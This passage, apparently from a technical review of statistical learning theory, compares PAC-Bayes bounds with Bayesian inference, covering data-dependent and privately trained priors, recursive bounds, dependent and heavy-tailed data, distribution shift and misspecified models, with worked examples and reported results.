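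A prior based on part of the sample can give a tighter bound than the oracle prior, which is chosen with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Dziugaite and colleagues constructed a toy problem with 100 examples in which a few input dimensions carry the label and a great many others contain only noise. A linear classifier goes through the examples once and adds each to its weights, with a step size of 1 for the first example, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The first 24 examples therefore contribute 98% of the variance of the accumulated noise. With the oracle prior, the average bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous. With the best prior given the first 24 examples, it is about 0.15.

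In the same study, the researchers applied this idea to a neural network trained on all the data, using a Gaussian around the final weights as the posterior. They centred the prior on the weights from a second training run, which started from the same initial weights but used only the first part of the data, in the same order. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this produced a bound of 11%, compared with a previous best of 46%. The bound became looser when they trained the network to a lower training error, which suggests that late training moves the weights in ways the prior can't predict.

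They also trained networks by minimising the bound. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a randomised network had an average error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, while the same network trained in the ordinary way had an error of 16%. Errors kept falling as more data went into the prior, up to about 90% of it, so most of the learning in these experiments happened while the prior was being built.

Later results by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) were much tighter. Their bound was 1.55% on MNIST, with half the data used to build the prior, and 16.7% on CIFAR-10, with 70% used.

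### Using the same examples twice

Another approach trains the prior on the whole sample but limits how much any single example can influence it. A training method is *ε-differentially private* if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Computer scientists developed this condition to protect personal data, but it also limits how closely a prior can fit chance patterns in the sample.

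Suppose someone trains the prior on one sample and computes the bound on a second, independent sample. The usual theorem applies, and the bound fails with probability at most δ′. If they use a single sample for both, an event that had probability p now has probability at most e^I·p + δ/2, where I is an upper limit on the *max-information* between the sample and the trained prior, with the δ/2 allowance included in its definition. The bound therefore fails with probability at most e^I·δ′ + δ/2, which equals δ when δ′ = (δ/2)e^(−I). Because the bound contains ln(1/δ′), using the sample twice adds I + ln 2 to the complexity term.

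For an ε-differentially private method, Rivasplata and colleagues take

I = nε²/2 + ε√((n/2) ln(4/δ))

which extends an earlier result by Dziugaite and Roy (2018) to other PAC-Bayes bounds. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 6.6 for ε = 0.01 and 336 for ε = 0.1. For ε = 1 it is about 30,400, and the kl bound then can't fall below 40% even if the network makes no training errors. The first term grows in proportion to n, so collecting more data doesn't reduce the penalty per example unless the training also becomes more private.

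Strict ε-privacy is also hard to achieve with the methods used to train neural networks. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, address both problems. They reduce the first term of the penalty from nε²/2 to nε²/8, which lowers the total for ε = 0.1 from 336 to 108. They also derive penalties for weaker forms of privacy that a common training method, *DP-SGD*, satisfies. DP-SGD limits the length of each example's contribution to a training step, then adds random noise to the step.

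The table gives their bounds for networks of several sizes. In every case, all the training examples enter the bound.

| Data and size of network | Data-independent prior | Prior trained with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million weights | 32.5% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 weights | 73.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million weights | vacuous | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million weights | vacuous | 75.7% |

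On MNIST, the posterior with the private prior has a higher training error (14.4% compared with 10.4%) but a better bound, because the complexity per example, including the privacy penalty, falls from 0.136 to 0.025. The CIFAR-10 bounds are only slightly better than the 90% error rate of guessing among ten classes. The noise that keeps the penalty small also makes the prior less accurate. Lampert and colleagues describe their results as a source of insight, not a guide for practitioners.

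A prior can also be stable without added noise. Rivasplata and colleagues take a Gibbs distribution computed from the whole sample,

π_S(h) ∝ μ(h) e^(−γ r(h))

where μ is a fixed distribution and γ is a fixed positive number. Replacing one example changes r(h) by at most 1/n, so no single example has much influence on the prior if γ is small compared with n. With probability at least 1−δ,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (1/√n) × [KL(ρ‖π_S) + 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + ln((1+√e)/δ)]

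With n = 60,000 and γ = 245, about √n, the penalty in the bound is only 0.04 for a learner that uses π_S itself as the posterior. Giving the data their full weight, γ = n, raises the penalty to about 4, which makes the bound vacuous. Moving the posterior away from the prior also increases the penalty sharply, because the KL divergence is divided by √n instead of n and is not under a square root. A divergence of 100 adds 0.41 to this bound, whereas with a data-independent prior the whole square-root term would be about 0.03.

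### Would a test set have done as well?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that bounds based on a split sample are often little better than a test-set bound. After training a prior on half the data, one could take the network at the centre of the prior as the final model and test it on the other half. They compared the two approaches on fourteen results from two papers by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, at a confidence level of 96.5%, and the test-set bound was tighter in thirteen. The table shows six of the fourteen.

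| Data and network | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half the data in the prior | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of the data in the prior | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

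The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network trained on all the data, while the test-set bound applies to a single network trained on part of it. The extra training could in principle more than offset the KL term, and on the Electricity data it narrowly did. In the other cases, the posterior improved too little on the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues explain that a tight bound requires a prior with small variance, which forces the posterior to stay very close to it.

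They also calculate how good a prior has to be. To get a bound of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with Catoni's bound, the prior must put a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on predictors with a training error below 1.65%. A prior that labels each image independently at random gives such predictors a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. A prior that sorts the images perfectly into 20 equal groups, two for each digit, and then labels each group independently at random still gives them only about 10⁻²⁰. A prior that sorts the images perfectly into ten groups and matches these with the ten digits at random would meet the requirement, with a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

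A prior that meets the requirement must therefore contain a lot of knowledge about the problem. When that knowledge comes from training on half the sample, the bound shows that the first round of training generalised, but not why. Picard-Weibel and colleagues use this to explain why larger networks had smaller KL divergences, a result that had surprised experimenters. Larger networks learned better priors from the first part of the data, so the posterior had less left to improve.

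Dziugaite and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They agreed that someone who only wants a tight bound should train on most of any extra data and keep a small part for testing. But they wanted to understand why training generalises, and they called a test-set bound "useless" for that purpose because it only certifies that a classifier works. This is a good reason to study how much of the final network the early examples determine. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the success of a prior trained on those examples also needs explaining.

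Lampert and colleagues accept the criticism of split samples and propose private training instead, because their bound also covers the training of the prior. Their bound on MNIST is much looser, at 23.3% compared with 1.55% from a split sample, but the networks and training methods also differ.

Some data-independent priors give tight bounds. Picard-Weibel and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Lotfi and others that favours networks that compress into short files, but they attribute its success to the idea that compressible networks generalise well, not to PAC-Bayes. That seems too strict, since PAC-Bayes incorporates such ideas through the prior, and a tight bound is evidence that this one is right. Their analysis also leaves out bounds that depend on the variance of the losses as well as the average empirical risk and the divergence.

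### Bayesian updating in batches

In Bayesian inference, by contrast, the final posterior is the same however the data are split. Suppose the ten coin tosses from earlier arrive in two batches, with three heads in the first five and five heads in the next five. Starting from the uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives Beta(4, 3) after the first batch. With this as the new prior, the second batch gives Beta(9, 3), the same posterior as updating on all ten tosses at once.

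This is the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues require, and Gibbs posteriors with a fixed learning rate have it too. The intermediate Bayesian posterior also reflects how much evidence it is based on. Beta(4, 3) and Beta(400, 300) both have a mean of 0.57, but the second is about ten times narrower, so the next five tosses will move it much less.

A split-sample PAC-Bayes bound loses the confidence gained from earlier batches. Wu and colleagues point out that the bound treats a prior trained on a few examples the same as one trained on many. If 60,000 examples arrive in six equal batches and each posterior becomes the next prior, the sample size n in the final bound is 10,000.

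### Recursive PAC-Bayes

*Recursive PAC-Bayes* recovers much of the lost confidence by bounding the risk of the prior as well. It builds on an earlier idea of Mhammedi and colleagues from 2019, who compared the posterior with a reference classifier h* trained on the first part of the sample:

R(ρ) = [R(ρ) − R(h*)] + R(h*)

The two classifiers agree on most examples, so the difference in brackets varies little and a smaller sample is enough to estimate it. The last term concerns a single classifier and has no KL divergence. But both terms can be estimated only from the second part of the sample.

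Wu and colleagues replace h* with the data-built prior π₁ and shrink its risk by a factor γ, usually between 0 and 1:

R(ρ) = [R(ρ) − γR(π₁)] + γR(π₁)

Suppose the sample has two parts, S₁ and S₂, and π₁ depends only on S₁. The learner uses S₂ to bound the difference in brackets, with π₁ as the prior. The last term is the risk of π₁, which is itself a posterior relative to a data-independent prior π₀. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior, including one built from only part of the sample, so the learner can bound R(π₁) with the whole sample. The KL(π₁‖π₀) term in that bound accounts for the use of S₁ to build π₁. The learner must fix the factor γ without looking at S₂, since otherwise the estimate of the difference would be biased.

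With γ = 1/2, the difference in brackets takes four values on a single example. It is 0 if both predictors are right, 1/2 if both are wrong, 1 if only the new one is wrong and −1/2 if only the old one is wrong. To get a tight bound, the method splits this difference into three yes-or-no questions, which are whether it is at least 0, at least 1/2 and at least 1. It then bounds the frequency of each "yes" separately and takes a weighted sum of the bounds.

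The learner can repeat the procedure by splitting S₁ again. With T batches, it builds a sequence of distributions π₁, …, π_T, each from one more batch than the last. If B_t is the bound on the risk of π_t and E_t is the bound on the difference in brackets at that step, then

B_t = E_t + γB_{t−1}

Each of the T bounds has a failure probability of δ/T. The bound at step t uses all the examples from batch t onwards, so the earliest distributions, which are based on the least data, have the most examples left to test them.

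Wu and colleagues compared this with the older methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Each has 60,000 training examples. The split methods used half of them for the prior. The recursive method used γ = 1/2, with small batches first and a final batch of 30,000.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
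| Data-independent prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Prior from half the data, with reference classifier | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 batches | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 batches | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 8 batches | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

The recursive bound is looser than the reference-classifier bound with two batches, but with eight it is the tightest in the comparison, and the network is also the most accurate. On MNIST, the first of the eight distributions was trained on only 469 examples, and its bound was 61.2%. Each later step halves the contribution of the previous bound, so the first bound adds only 61.2%/128, or about 0.5 percentage points, to the final 15.8%. Most of the rest comes from the differences at the last few steps, which were between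 7% and 8%. If further steps had the same difference as the last one, 7.4%, the bound would level off at twice that, 14.8%, so more batches alone wouldn't bring it close to the error rate.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as having "no information loss", but its results depend on how the data are divided, while a Bayesian posterior does not. The same 60,000 MNIST examples give a bound of 32.1% with two batches and 15.8% with eight. The learner has to choose the batches and γ well.

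The objection about test sets applies to this method too. In the MNIST experiment with eight batches, the seventh distribution had learned from 30,000 examples and had a test error of 9.9%. The other 30,000 weren't used to build it. If its error on them was about the same, an ordinary test-set bound would have been about 10%, well below 15.8%. The networks in this comparison were also far less accurate than those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, so the results are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how tight a bound can be in practice.

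### Tuning the prior without a correction

Bayesians also build priors from data. In *empirical Bayes*, the analyst chooses the prior that gives the observed data the highest marginal likelihood, then updates it on the same data, without holding any out or adding a penalty for the reuse. Dziugaite and colleagues relate this approach to their own method, which trains by minimising a bound, but they leave the examples used to build the prior out of the bound.

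Choosing the prior that maximizes the marginal likelihood can go badly wrong with a single coin. For 8 heads in 10 tosses, the marginal likelihood is 1/495 under the uniform prior. Among priors with mean 0.8, it rises toward 1/149 as the prior narrows around 0.8. An analyst who maximizes it therefore becomes certain, after ten tosses, that the coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.8.

The method works much better for many related problems. If an analyst tosses a thousand coins from one mint ten times each, they can use all the tosses to estimate a prior over the coins' biases, then update it for each coin using that coin's own tosses. No coin has much influence on the prior, so counting its tosses twice does little harm. Private training also relies on each example having little influence, but it enforces a limit on that influence and adds a term to the bound to account for it.

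A Bayesian can avoid double counting by putting a prior on the settings of the prior and averaging over them instead of picking the best. For the coin that landed heads 8 times in 10, suppose the analyst chose two priors before the tosses, one uniform and one with all its probability at 0.8, and gave them equal weight. The observed tosses are about 3.3 times as probable under the second prior, so its posterior probability is 77%. The other 23% goes to the uniform prior, which the tosses update to Beta(9, 3), a distribution over a range of biases.

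## What each framework assumes about how the data arise

Learning theorists call PAC-Bayes bounds *distribution-free* because they hold whatever distribution the data come from. McAllester's bound still assumes i.i.d. data and a loss between 0 and 1. Bayesian inference needs neither assumption, but it needs a full probability model of the data. That model can describe dependence, missing records or change over time, but only if the modeller includes them.

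### Where the assumptions enter the proof

The proof of Catoni's bound needs a limit on an exponential moment for each fixed rule h. If ℓᵢ(h) is the loss on the ith mango, independence splits this moment into a product:

E_S[e^(λ[R(h) − r(h)])] = E[e^((λ/n)[R(h) − ℓ₁(h)])] × … × E[e^((λ/n)[R(h) − ℓₙ(h)])]

The mangoes share one distribution, so every loss has the same average, R(h), which is also the expected loss on a future mango. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by e^(λ²/(8n²)), and the product of the n factors is at most e^(λ²/(8n)).

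To relax one of these assumptions, a researcher has to find another way to limit the exponential moment.

### Dependent data

Suppose the 200 mangoes arrive in 20 crates of ten, and all the mangoes in a crate have the same score and ripeness. The sample then contains only 20 independent observations, so Hoeffding's lemma limits the moment to e^(λ²/160) instead of e^(λ²/1600). For a rule chosen in advance with a true risk of 0.2, the usual margin of 0.087 fails whenever the rule errs on two crates or fewer, which happens in 21% of samples, above the 5% that δ allows. Catoni's bound with n = 20 and λ = 30 is valid, but gives 0.480 for rule 6, compared with 0.220 for independent mangoes.

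A Bayesian can make the same mistake. Suppose rule 6 misjudges two crates and another rule misjudges three. If the likelihood treats all 200 labels as independent, with a 10% flip rate, the other rule's ten extra mistakes favour rule 6 by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one. If labels flip a whole crate at a time, the ratio is only nine to one. The Bayesian can fix this by changing the likelihood, without a new theorem, but has to know that labels flip by crate.

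*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces the use of an effective sample size in learning theory to a 1994 paper by Yu, who divided a dependent sequence into nearly independent blocks and counted the blocks.

*Martingale* versions of PAC-Bayes compare each loss with its expected value given everything observed before it. The difference averages to zero whatever happened earlier, so the proof can limit the factors one at a time, from last to first. This gives the same limit as for independent data, but the bound concerns the average of those conditional expectations, which may differ from the risk on a new mango. In the crate example, the first mango in a crate reveals the losses on the other nine, so the bound is valid but gives little information about the next crate.

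Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, argue that martingales don't arise naturally in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. They use results for *Markov chains* instead, which are sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. The margin in their bound grows with the square root of the *mixing time*, the number of steps until the chain's state barely depends on where it started. If the true mixing time is 25 steps and someone enters 1, the margin is five times too small. Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from how quickly correlations in the rewards fade. They choose cautious values, but the certificate still depends on the estimate not being too low.

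Karagulyan and Alquier (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, go further towards removing this kind of guess. They assume that the inputs form a Markov chain, that every input has the same distribution, and that each label depends only on the current input. The *pseudo-spectral gap* γ measures how quickly the chain forgets its past. It is 1 for independent inputs and close to 0 for a chain that changes very slowly. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed λ below n/10, with probability at least 1−δ, for every ρ at once:

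R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + 2λ(1 + 1/(nγ))/(n − 10λ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(λγ)

For example, suppose each input is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise. Then γ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so 10,000 examples count as roughly 1,900 independent ones. With 20 equally weighted rules, δ = 0.05 and a well-chosen λ, the margin for a single rule is 0.190. For independent inputs, this bound would give a margin of 0.075, while the standard inequality gives 0.017, so the bound is loose even without dependence.

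Earlier bounds for dependent data required the user to assume a limit on the dependence. Karagulyan and Alquier point out that a bound that assumes γ is at least 0.1 is invalid if γ is 0.05. They instead estimate γ from the observed sequence and include the estimation error in the guarantee. Without strong further assumptions, this works only when the chain has finitely many states. Even then, γ can't be too small for the sample size, and rare states make γ harder to estimate.

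In simulations with 20 states, the bounds using the estimated and true gaps were very similar at the larger sample sizes, and both were vacuous at the smallest. However, the simulations set a tuning constant much smaller than the theorem permits for at most 10,000 examples, so they are better evidence for the estimate of γ than for the exact value of the bound.

Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, study data that divide into independent cycles with visible boundaries, like the crates. Their bound uses the observed cycle lengths and doesn't require an estimate of the mixing time. It still contains one unknown term, which depends on how much very long cycles contribute to the average length. If the cycles have a known maximum length, a suitable setting removes this term. The effective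 sample size is about n divided by the average cycle length, or 20 for the crates. Banerjee and Alquier prove that no method can improve on this scaling in general.

### Losses without an upper limit

Suppose a predictor has zero loss on all but one example in a million, where its loss is 10 million. Its risk is 10, but 99.98% of samples of 200 include no such example. The rare loss could have been any size, so no finite bound on the risk computed from the sample can hold for every distribution. For a non-negative loss, the exponential moment is at most e^(λR(h)), but this expression contains R(h), the unknown risk we are trying to bound.

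Researchers therefore replace the upper limit with an assumption about how often large losses occur. Let V = R(h) − ℓ(h) be the difference between the risk and the loss on one example. The loss is *sub-Gaussian* with variance factor s² if

ln E[e^(tV)] ≤ t²s²/2 for every t

For a fixed rule and independent examples, this limits the logarithm of the exponential moment to λ²s²/(2n). A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition with s = 1/2, which gives the earlier limit. A *sub-gamma* loss may have heavier tails. It satisfies

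ln E[e^(tV)] ≤ t²s²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c

Other results need only a limit on a moment, such as the average squared loss. Rivasplata and colleagues cite a 2019 bound by Holland, which requires a single limit on this average to hold for all hypotheses, and a 2018 bound by Alquier and Guedj, which uses weaker moment conditions but replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance. In each case the user must supply a constant, and the sample can't rule out rare losses that would make that constant wrong.

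### What the regression bound needs to know

Linear regression shows what these constants involve. Germain and colleagues assume that each input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σx². The label is y = w*·x plus Gaussian noise with variance σε². The learner predicts w·x and has squared loss (y − w·x)². Its prior on the weights w is Gaussian, centred on zero, with variance σπ² for each weight. Their bound for sub-gamma losses is

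R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/n + s²/(2(1 − c))

with c = 2σx²σπ² and s² = 2[σx²(σπ²d + ‖w*‖²) + σε²(1 − c)]

The learner knows d and σπ², but not w*, which it is trying to learn, or σε², the lowest risk that any predictor can achieve. The formula also assumes that the true relation is linear and the inputs are Gaussian. Bayesian linear regression doesn't need the assumption about the inputs, because it only models the labels given the inputs.

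In the 20-input simulation described earlier, w* had length 1/2 and the noise variance was 1/9. The log loss was the squared loss divided by four, plus a constant, which gave s² ≈ 0.280 and c ≈ 0.005. The last term of the bound was therefore 0.141. With a w* of length 2, the term would have been 1.08. Germain and colleagues could calculate it because they had generated the data themselves.

The derivation also wrongly averages each example's factor over the prior before multiplying the results, as if each example had its own weights w. All the examples share the same w, and their losses are independent only once w is fixed, so the constant term of 0.141 doesn't follow. In this simulation, the correct exponential moment at full weight (λ = n) is infinite from 200 examples onwards, but the comparison of bounds ran to a million examples.

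Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression*, a paper that Germain co-wrote, average over the sample with w fixed. The prediction error y − w·x is then Gaussian, and its variance is the risk R(w) = σx²‖w* − w‖² + σε². This gives an exact formula:

E_S[e^(λ[R(w) − r(w)])] = e^(λR(w)) / (1 + 2λR(w)/n)^(n/2)

The earlier derivation kept only the numerator. With the denominator included, the ratio approaches 1 as n grows with λ fixed, so the bound is tighter. But the proof still requires averaging this ratio over the prior, and for a Gaussian prior the average is infinite unless λ is below about 1/c.

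This restriction prevents the bound from converging to the true risk. If ρ is centred on w*, its KL divergence from the prior is at least ‖w*‖²/(2σπ²). Dividing this divergence by a λ below 1/c gives more than σx²‖w*‖², whatever the width of the prior. In a large sample, the bound therefore exceeds σx²‖w*‖² + σε², which is the risk of predicting zero for every input. For the simulation's weights and noise, that risk is 0.36, and the lowest possible risk is 0.11.

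A prior that allows only a limited range of weights avoids this problem. If V is the highest risk in that range, the logarithm of the averaged moment is at most 2λ²V²/n. Choosing λ = √n then makes the whole margin shrink as data accumulate, provided the KL divergence grows more slowly than √n. But V again depends on the true weights and the noise, which are unknown. Rivasplata and colleagues give a bound for squared loss that doesn't require Gaussian data, but it contains the lowest achievable risk and the true covariance of the inputs, which are also unknown.

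### When the deployment data differ

Suppose a quarter of the sampled mangoes score between 5 and 7. Rule 6 is wrong on 40% of these and right on all the others, so its risk is 0.10. The packing house then switches to an orchard where 80% of mangoes score between 5 and 7. The rule's risk rises to 0.32, above McAllester's bound of 0.267, which holds only for the old orchard.

A Bayesian who assumes a single flip rate will expect about 10% mistakes at the new orchard too. A model with a separate rate for each range of scores does much better. With uniform priors and 20 mistakes among the 50 mangoes in the middle range, its posterior mean rates are 40% there and 0.7% elsewhere. If the packing house knows the new mix of scores, the model predicts 32% mistakes.

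PAC-Bayes can also use the new mix by weighting each loss by how much more common that kind of mango has become. The weights are 0.80/0.25 = 3.2 in the middle range and 0.20/0.75 = 0.27 elsewhere. The weighted empirical risk is 0.32, but a single weighted loss can now be as large as 3.2, so the bound rises to 0.85. A cruder correction adds the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. That distance is 0.55 here, and the bound becomes 0.82. Both bounds are valid but too loose to be very useful. The Bayesian's 32% is more informative, but it is an estimate, not an upper limit.

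Zitouni and colleagues use such weights to evaluate one decision rule with data collected under another. They can calculate the ratio because they know both rules. They also cap large weights, which only lowers the estimated reward, so their certificate remains valid. But capping the weights on the mango losses would lower the estimated risk and could make the bound false.

Weighting doesn't help if the relation between score and ripeness changes, for example because the new mangoes have thicker skins. A Bayesian can model this change as an unknown shift in the cut-off. Suppose the posterior for the old cut-off has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the prior on an independent shift has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation for the new cut-off is 1.02, and if the prior's is 0.1, it is 0.22. The old mangoes provide no evidence about which prior on the shift is right.

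*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (Tang and Liu, 2025) gives PAC-Bayes bounds for networks that change, such as social graphs that new members join, where the data are neither independent nor identically distributed. The bounds include explicit terms for dependence and change, and the gap between risk and empirical risk goes to zero only under further conditions.

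Missing records can make the recorded data follow a different distribution from the full data. Suppose a coin lands heads in 8 of 10 recorded tosses, but half of all tails go unrecorded. The best-fitting probability of heads is then 2/3, not 0.8. A Bayesian can correct for this by including the recording process in the likelihood. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound computed from the recorded tosses applies only to future recorded tosses.

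| Framework | What it must assume | Can anyone check it? | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | A prior chosen without the sample | Yes, from how the learner chose it | The bound can be false on every sample |
| PAC-Bayes | Independent data, or a limit on the dependence | Partly; tests detect some kinds of dependence | The margin is too small |
| PAC-Bayes | A bounded loss, or a limit on its tails | An upper limit, often from the definition of the loss; tails, only partly | Rare large losses can make the bound false |
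| Bayesian | A likelihood that describes how the data arise | Partly, by comparing the data with simulations from the model | The posterior probabilities can be wrong |
| Bayesian | A prior that matches how often parameter values occur | Only with many similar problems | 95% credible sets may not have 95% average coverage |
| Both | New data like the old, or a correct account of the change | Inputs, without labels; their relation to the labels, only with new labels | The guarantee doesn't cover the new data |

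## When no parameter value is true: where the Bayesian posterior goes

Bayesian guarantees about parameters assume that some parameter value gives the true distribution of the data. If none does, the model is *misspecified*. Jewson considers this the usual case, because a likelihood almost never represents exactly how the data arose.

A poor prior is a milder problem than a model that excludes the truth. Enough data usually outweighs a poor prior, as 50,000 real labels outweighed a prior worth 1,000 imaginary ones in the earlier example of two classifiers, but no amount of data lets the posterior reach a truth outside the model.

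More data can't fix a misspecified model. Rule 6 misjudges 40% of the mangoes that score between 5 and 7 and none of the others. If a model has a single flip rate, its posterior will concentrate around the overall rate of 10%, which is wrong for every mango. Another thousand mangoes would only narrow the posterior around 10%.

### The KL-closest parameter

Let P₀ be the true distribution of one observation and P_θ the distribution that the model gives it at parameter value θ. With log loss, the risk of θ is

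R(θ) = KL(P₀‖P_θ) + a constant that doesn't depend on θ

The value with the lowest risk, θ*, is therefore the one whose data distribution is closest to the true one in KL divergence. (The KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound instead compares distributions over hypotheses.) The posterior odds of θ* against another value θ are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is about n[R(θ) − R(θ*)]. This term grows with n while the prior odds stay fixed, so we would expect the posterior to concentrate at θ*.

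*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates this with a model that allows a coin only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the true probability is 0.6, the divergence is 0.10 for the value 0.8 and 0.38 for the value 0.2, so the posterior goes to 0.8, but more slowly than it would with a correct model. After 50 tosses, heads do not outnumber tails in about 10% of samples, compared with about two in a million if the true probability were 0.8.

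If the coin is fair, the two values are equally wrong. In 37% of samples of 100 tosses, one side comes up at least 55 times, and the posterior then favours one value by at least 4¹⁰, about a million, to one. Which value it favours is random and keeps changing with further tosses. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that under certain conditions the posterior is eventually confined to a particular set of parameter values. That set can contain more than one value, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges within it. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point.

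Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. They show that the posterior concentrates near the KL-closest distribution under two main conditions. The prior must give enough probability to distributions that are almost as close to the truth, and the model must not be too complex. Their measure of complexity is stricter than the usual one because it must cover mixtures of the model's distributions, which may lie outside the model. As a consequence, a Bayesian who assumes Gaussian errors in a regression can still recover the true curve when the errors have another shape.

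The condition on complexity matters. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that prior probability near the closest distribution isn't enough for the posterior to concentrate there. The two-coin model suggests why. Under misspecification, a bad hypothesis is much more likely to be leading after 50 tosses, and in a large model any of many bad hypotheses might be leading at a given time.

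### Credible intervals of the wrong width

Even when the posterior goes to the right place, its spread can be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that in smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior still approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. For a single parameter, two variances are involved:

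variance of the posterior ≈ 1/(nV)

variance of the estimate over repeated samples ≈ D/(nV²)

V is the curvature of the risk at θ*, and D is the variance across observations of the slope of the log loss there. If the model is correct, D equals V and the two variances agree. Otherwise they generally differ, because the posterior variance uses only the curvature. Statisticians call the second expression the *sandwich* variance, because with several parameters D becomes a matrix between two copies of the inverse of V. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the usual smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameter, provided the log prior density is also concave.

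As an example, Kleijn and van der Vaart model measurements as Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1, although the true variance is 4. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval is the sample mean ± 1.96/√n. The sample mean has a standard deviation of 2/√n, so the interval extends only 0.98 standard deviations to each side and contains the true mean in 67% of samples.

This figure is the same for every n. The posterior converges to the true mean, but its interval is always about half as wide as it should be. With 100 measurements it is ±0.20 instead of ±0.39, and with 10,000 it is ±0.020 instead of ±0.039.

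| True variance (the model assumes 1) | Coverage of the 95% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 16 | 38% |
| 100 | 16% |

Coverage can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the true data distribution. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) likewise finds that credible sets in hierarchical models, where groups of observations have their own parameters, can have coverage below or above their nominal level.

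### A regression that gets worse with more data

In the Gaussian example, the posterior mean was still a good estimate. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments show that a misspecified model can also predict badly, at sample sizes where a correct model would predict well. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), a shorter version with the same title, explains the cause more fully.

Their simplest data set comes from tossing a fair coin for each point. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, the point is (0, 0). The true curve is the flat line y = 0, and about half the points lie exactly on it.

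The Bayesian chooses among polynomials of degree 0 to 50, or averages over them. Each model assumes Gaussian noise with the same unknown variance at every x, which is false here because half the data have no noise. The problem is otherwise favourable. The models include the true curve. The KL-closest distribution is the flat line with a noise variance equal to the overall average, and it also gives the lowest squared error of any distribution in the models. The prior on the degree p is proportional to 1/[(p+2)(ln(p+2))²], which gives degree 0 about 56% of the prior probability.

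Even so, as the sample grows, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree. With 100 points, its average curve bends visibly away from the flat line. If the Bayesian deletes the points at (0, 0), which all lie on the correct curve, the same method predicts very well.

The main experiment replaces the powers of x with 50 independent Gaussian inputs, of which only the first four affect y. Half the points again have every input and y equal to zero. Averaged over 30 runs, the squared error of standard Bayesian prediction was about three times the best achievable until about 100 points, and the error predicted by the posterior was smaller than the actual error. Standard Bayes then recovered slowly, and took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. When the noise really was constant, it performed very well, and the extra inputs made almost no difference.

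Grünwald and van Ommen call this behaviour inconsistency, but they acknowledge they haven't proved it. With finitely many models, the posterior eventually finds the best distribution. Their results suggest that with infinitely many it never would. Grünwald and Langford proved this in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen also describe their data as "evilly chosen", but a smaller version of the problem remains when the easy points have a little noise of their own. Their 2017 paper also cites work by de Heide in which their remedy did substantially better than standard Bayes on several real data sets. The harm at ordinary sample sizes is real even if the posterior is eventually consistent.

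### Why points that fit too well do harm

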